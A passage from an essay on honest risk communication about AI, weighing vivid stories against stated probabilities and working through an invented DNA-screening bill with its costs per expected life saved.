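| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

The gruesome wording raised the average offer by 87% for the smaller risk but by only 24% for the larger one. If that pattern is real, vivid wording is a poor way to correct insensitivity to scale, because it increases concern more for smaller risks than for larger ones. But with so few students, the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

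Other evidence on probability neglect is mixed. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* records a large, failed attempt to replicate another finding from the paper that reported the shock study. The replication found a small effect in the opposite direction, but it concerned attractive outcomes, so it does not directly test whether people neglect probability when they are afraid. *Money does not stink* reports an experiment with real consequences, in which people were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with unpleasant smells than when they gambled with money. Probability neglect is plausible for unpleasant outcomes, but its size is uncertain, and results from bad smells may not apply to a risk like a pandemic.

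Sunstein accepts some vivid descriptions. He points out that people neglect some real dangers altogether, and advises a government that wants to raise concern about a genuine danger to describe the worst case instead of quoting statistics. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he adds that people are far more likely to protect themselves when somebody reminds them of past cases that went wrong.

This advice is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about whether the danger is real. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% will think a vivid story corrects the public's complacency, while someone who puts it at 0.001% will think the same story causes panic. A fairer test is whether speakers would accept the same method from their opponents. A company that opposes safety testing could tell the story of a child who died because testing delayed an AI-designed drug. Anyone who would object that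 the child is invented, or that such delays are rare, should hold Marta's story to the same standard.

A system like the one in *The As-If Machine* would make manipulation even easier. Whoever runs it chooses the scenario and could make an invented risk feel as close as a real one. The researchers told participants beforehand what the scenario would be, but another operator could choose not to.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a different objection in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. After the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, strangers sent so many toys and gifts that the fairly wealthy town struggled to deal with them. Many children elsewhere needed help more. Bloom would rather people cared about others' welfare in general and worked out where help would do the most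 good.

On this view, Raine's story could draw attention away from pandemics and toward chatbots. Bloom also argues that empathy is a poor guide to problems such as climate change, where the people who would lose out from a policy are alive now and most of those it would help are unknown. AI risk is similar. A founder whose start-up might close because of a safety law can tell her story to a legislator, but the people the law would save cannot tell theirs.

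Daryl Cameron thinks people suppress their feelings for large groups to avoid being overwhelmed. He and two other psychologists have argued that empathy is narrow partly because people choose to limit it. If so, a speaker may be able to widen people's concern instead of giving up on empathy. People who stop responding to one victim also may not help others instead. They didn't in the Rokia experiment, though later researchers could not reproduce its main result.

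A speaker has to answer the two objections differently. Stating the odds clearly can reduce probability neglect, although people may still pay too little attention to them. It doesn't answer Bloom's objection, which would apply even if Marta's death were certain. The speaker can answer that objection only by showing that the proposed law is a better use of attention and money than the alternatives.

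### What an honest description includes

Any of the five descriptions can be part of an honest message if the speaker adds what it leaves out. The first thing to add is the probability and how uncertain it is. For the invented pandemic, the speaker would give the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 and explain where it comes from. If no estimate is defensible, the speaker should say so rather than choose a convenient one.

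The speaker should also say who disagrees and why. Some people doubt that AI adds much to this danger, because growing a pathogen takes laboratory skill that no chatbot can supply. Others reply that an AI system can help a beginner find out why an experiment failed. Mentioning the disagreement may not weaken the warning. Sunstein cites a study in which people received one estimate of a risk from the government and another from industry, and gave more weight to the more alarming estimate, whichever side it came from. For the same reason, mentioning the disagreement may not stop an audience from becoming too frightened.

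Third, listeners need to know whether the case is typical. Someone describing the Microsoft study should add that it concerned one step and that most of the gap has since closed. Someone telling a story about a chatbot and a suicide should say how many similar cases people have reported, or that nobody knows how many.

Finally, the speaker should explain what the proposed policy would and would not change. A law on DNA orders, for example, would make one route to an AI-assisted pandemic harder and leave others open. People will pay far more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it by the same amount, so it is tempting to overstate the law's effect and promise that it will "stop" such pandemics.

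Suppose a bill would require every DNA supplier to check its orders and AI companies to test whether their models help people make pathogens. It would cost $500 million a year and remove a quarter of the risk that AI adds. These figures are invented too. A version for voters might read:

> Researchers have shown that AI can disguise dangerous proteins from the software that checks DNA orders. An update fixed most of the problem, but the law does not require suppliers to check orders. Nobody has used AI to start a pandemic, and experts disagree about whether anyone could. Estimates of the yearly chance run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. A bad case could kill 10 million people. This bill would make an attack harder, though not impossible. Your senator sits on the committee that votes on it next month.

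The last sentence is there because a frightened reader who can do nothing may stop thinking about the subject. The message doesn't include an expected death toll or a cost per life because most voters would have little to compare those figures with.

A legislator needs more of the arithmetic, along with the name of the agency that would enforce the law, the groups that support it and a similar programme for comparison. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, removing a quarter of the risk would prevent about 100 expected American deaths a year, at a cost of roughly $5 million each. That is below the $7 million that Shulman and Thornley take from the Department of Transportation's range. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the cost rises to about $50 million each, which is too high by the same standard. If the legislator also counts people in other countries, the bill would prevent about 2,500 expected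 deaths a year at the higher chance, at $200,000 each, or 250 at the lower chance, at $2 million each. An honest briefing would show all four costs, because the case for the bill depends on which probability the legislator believes and whose lives they count.
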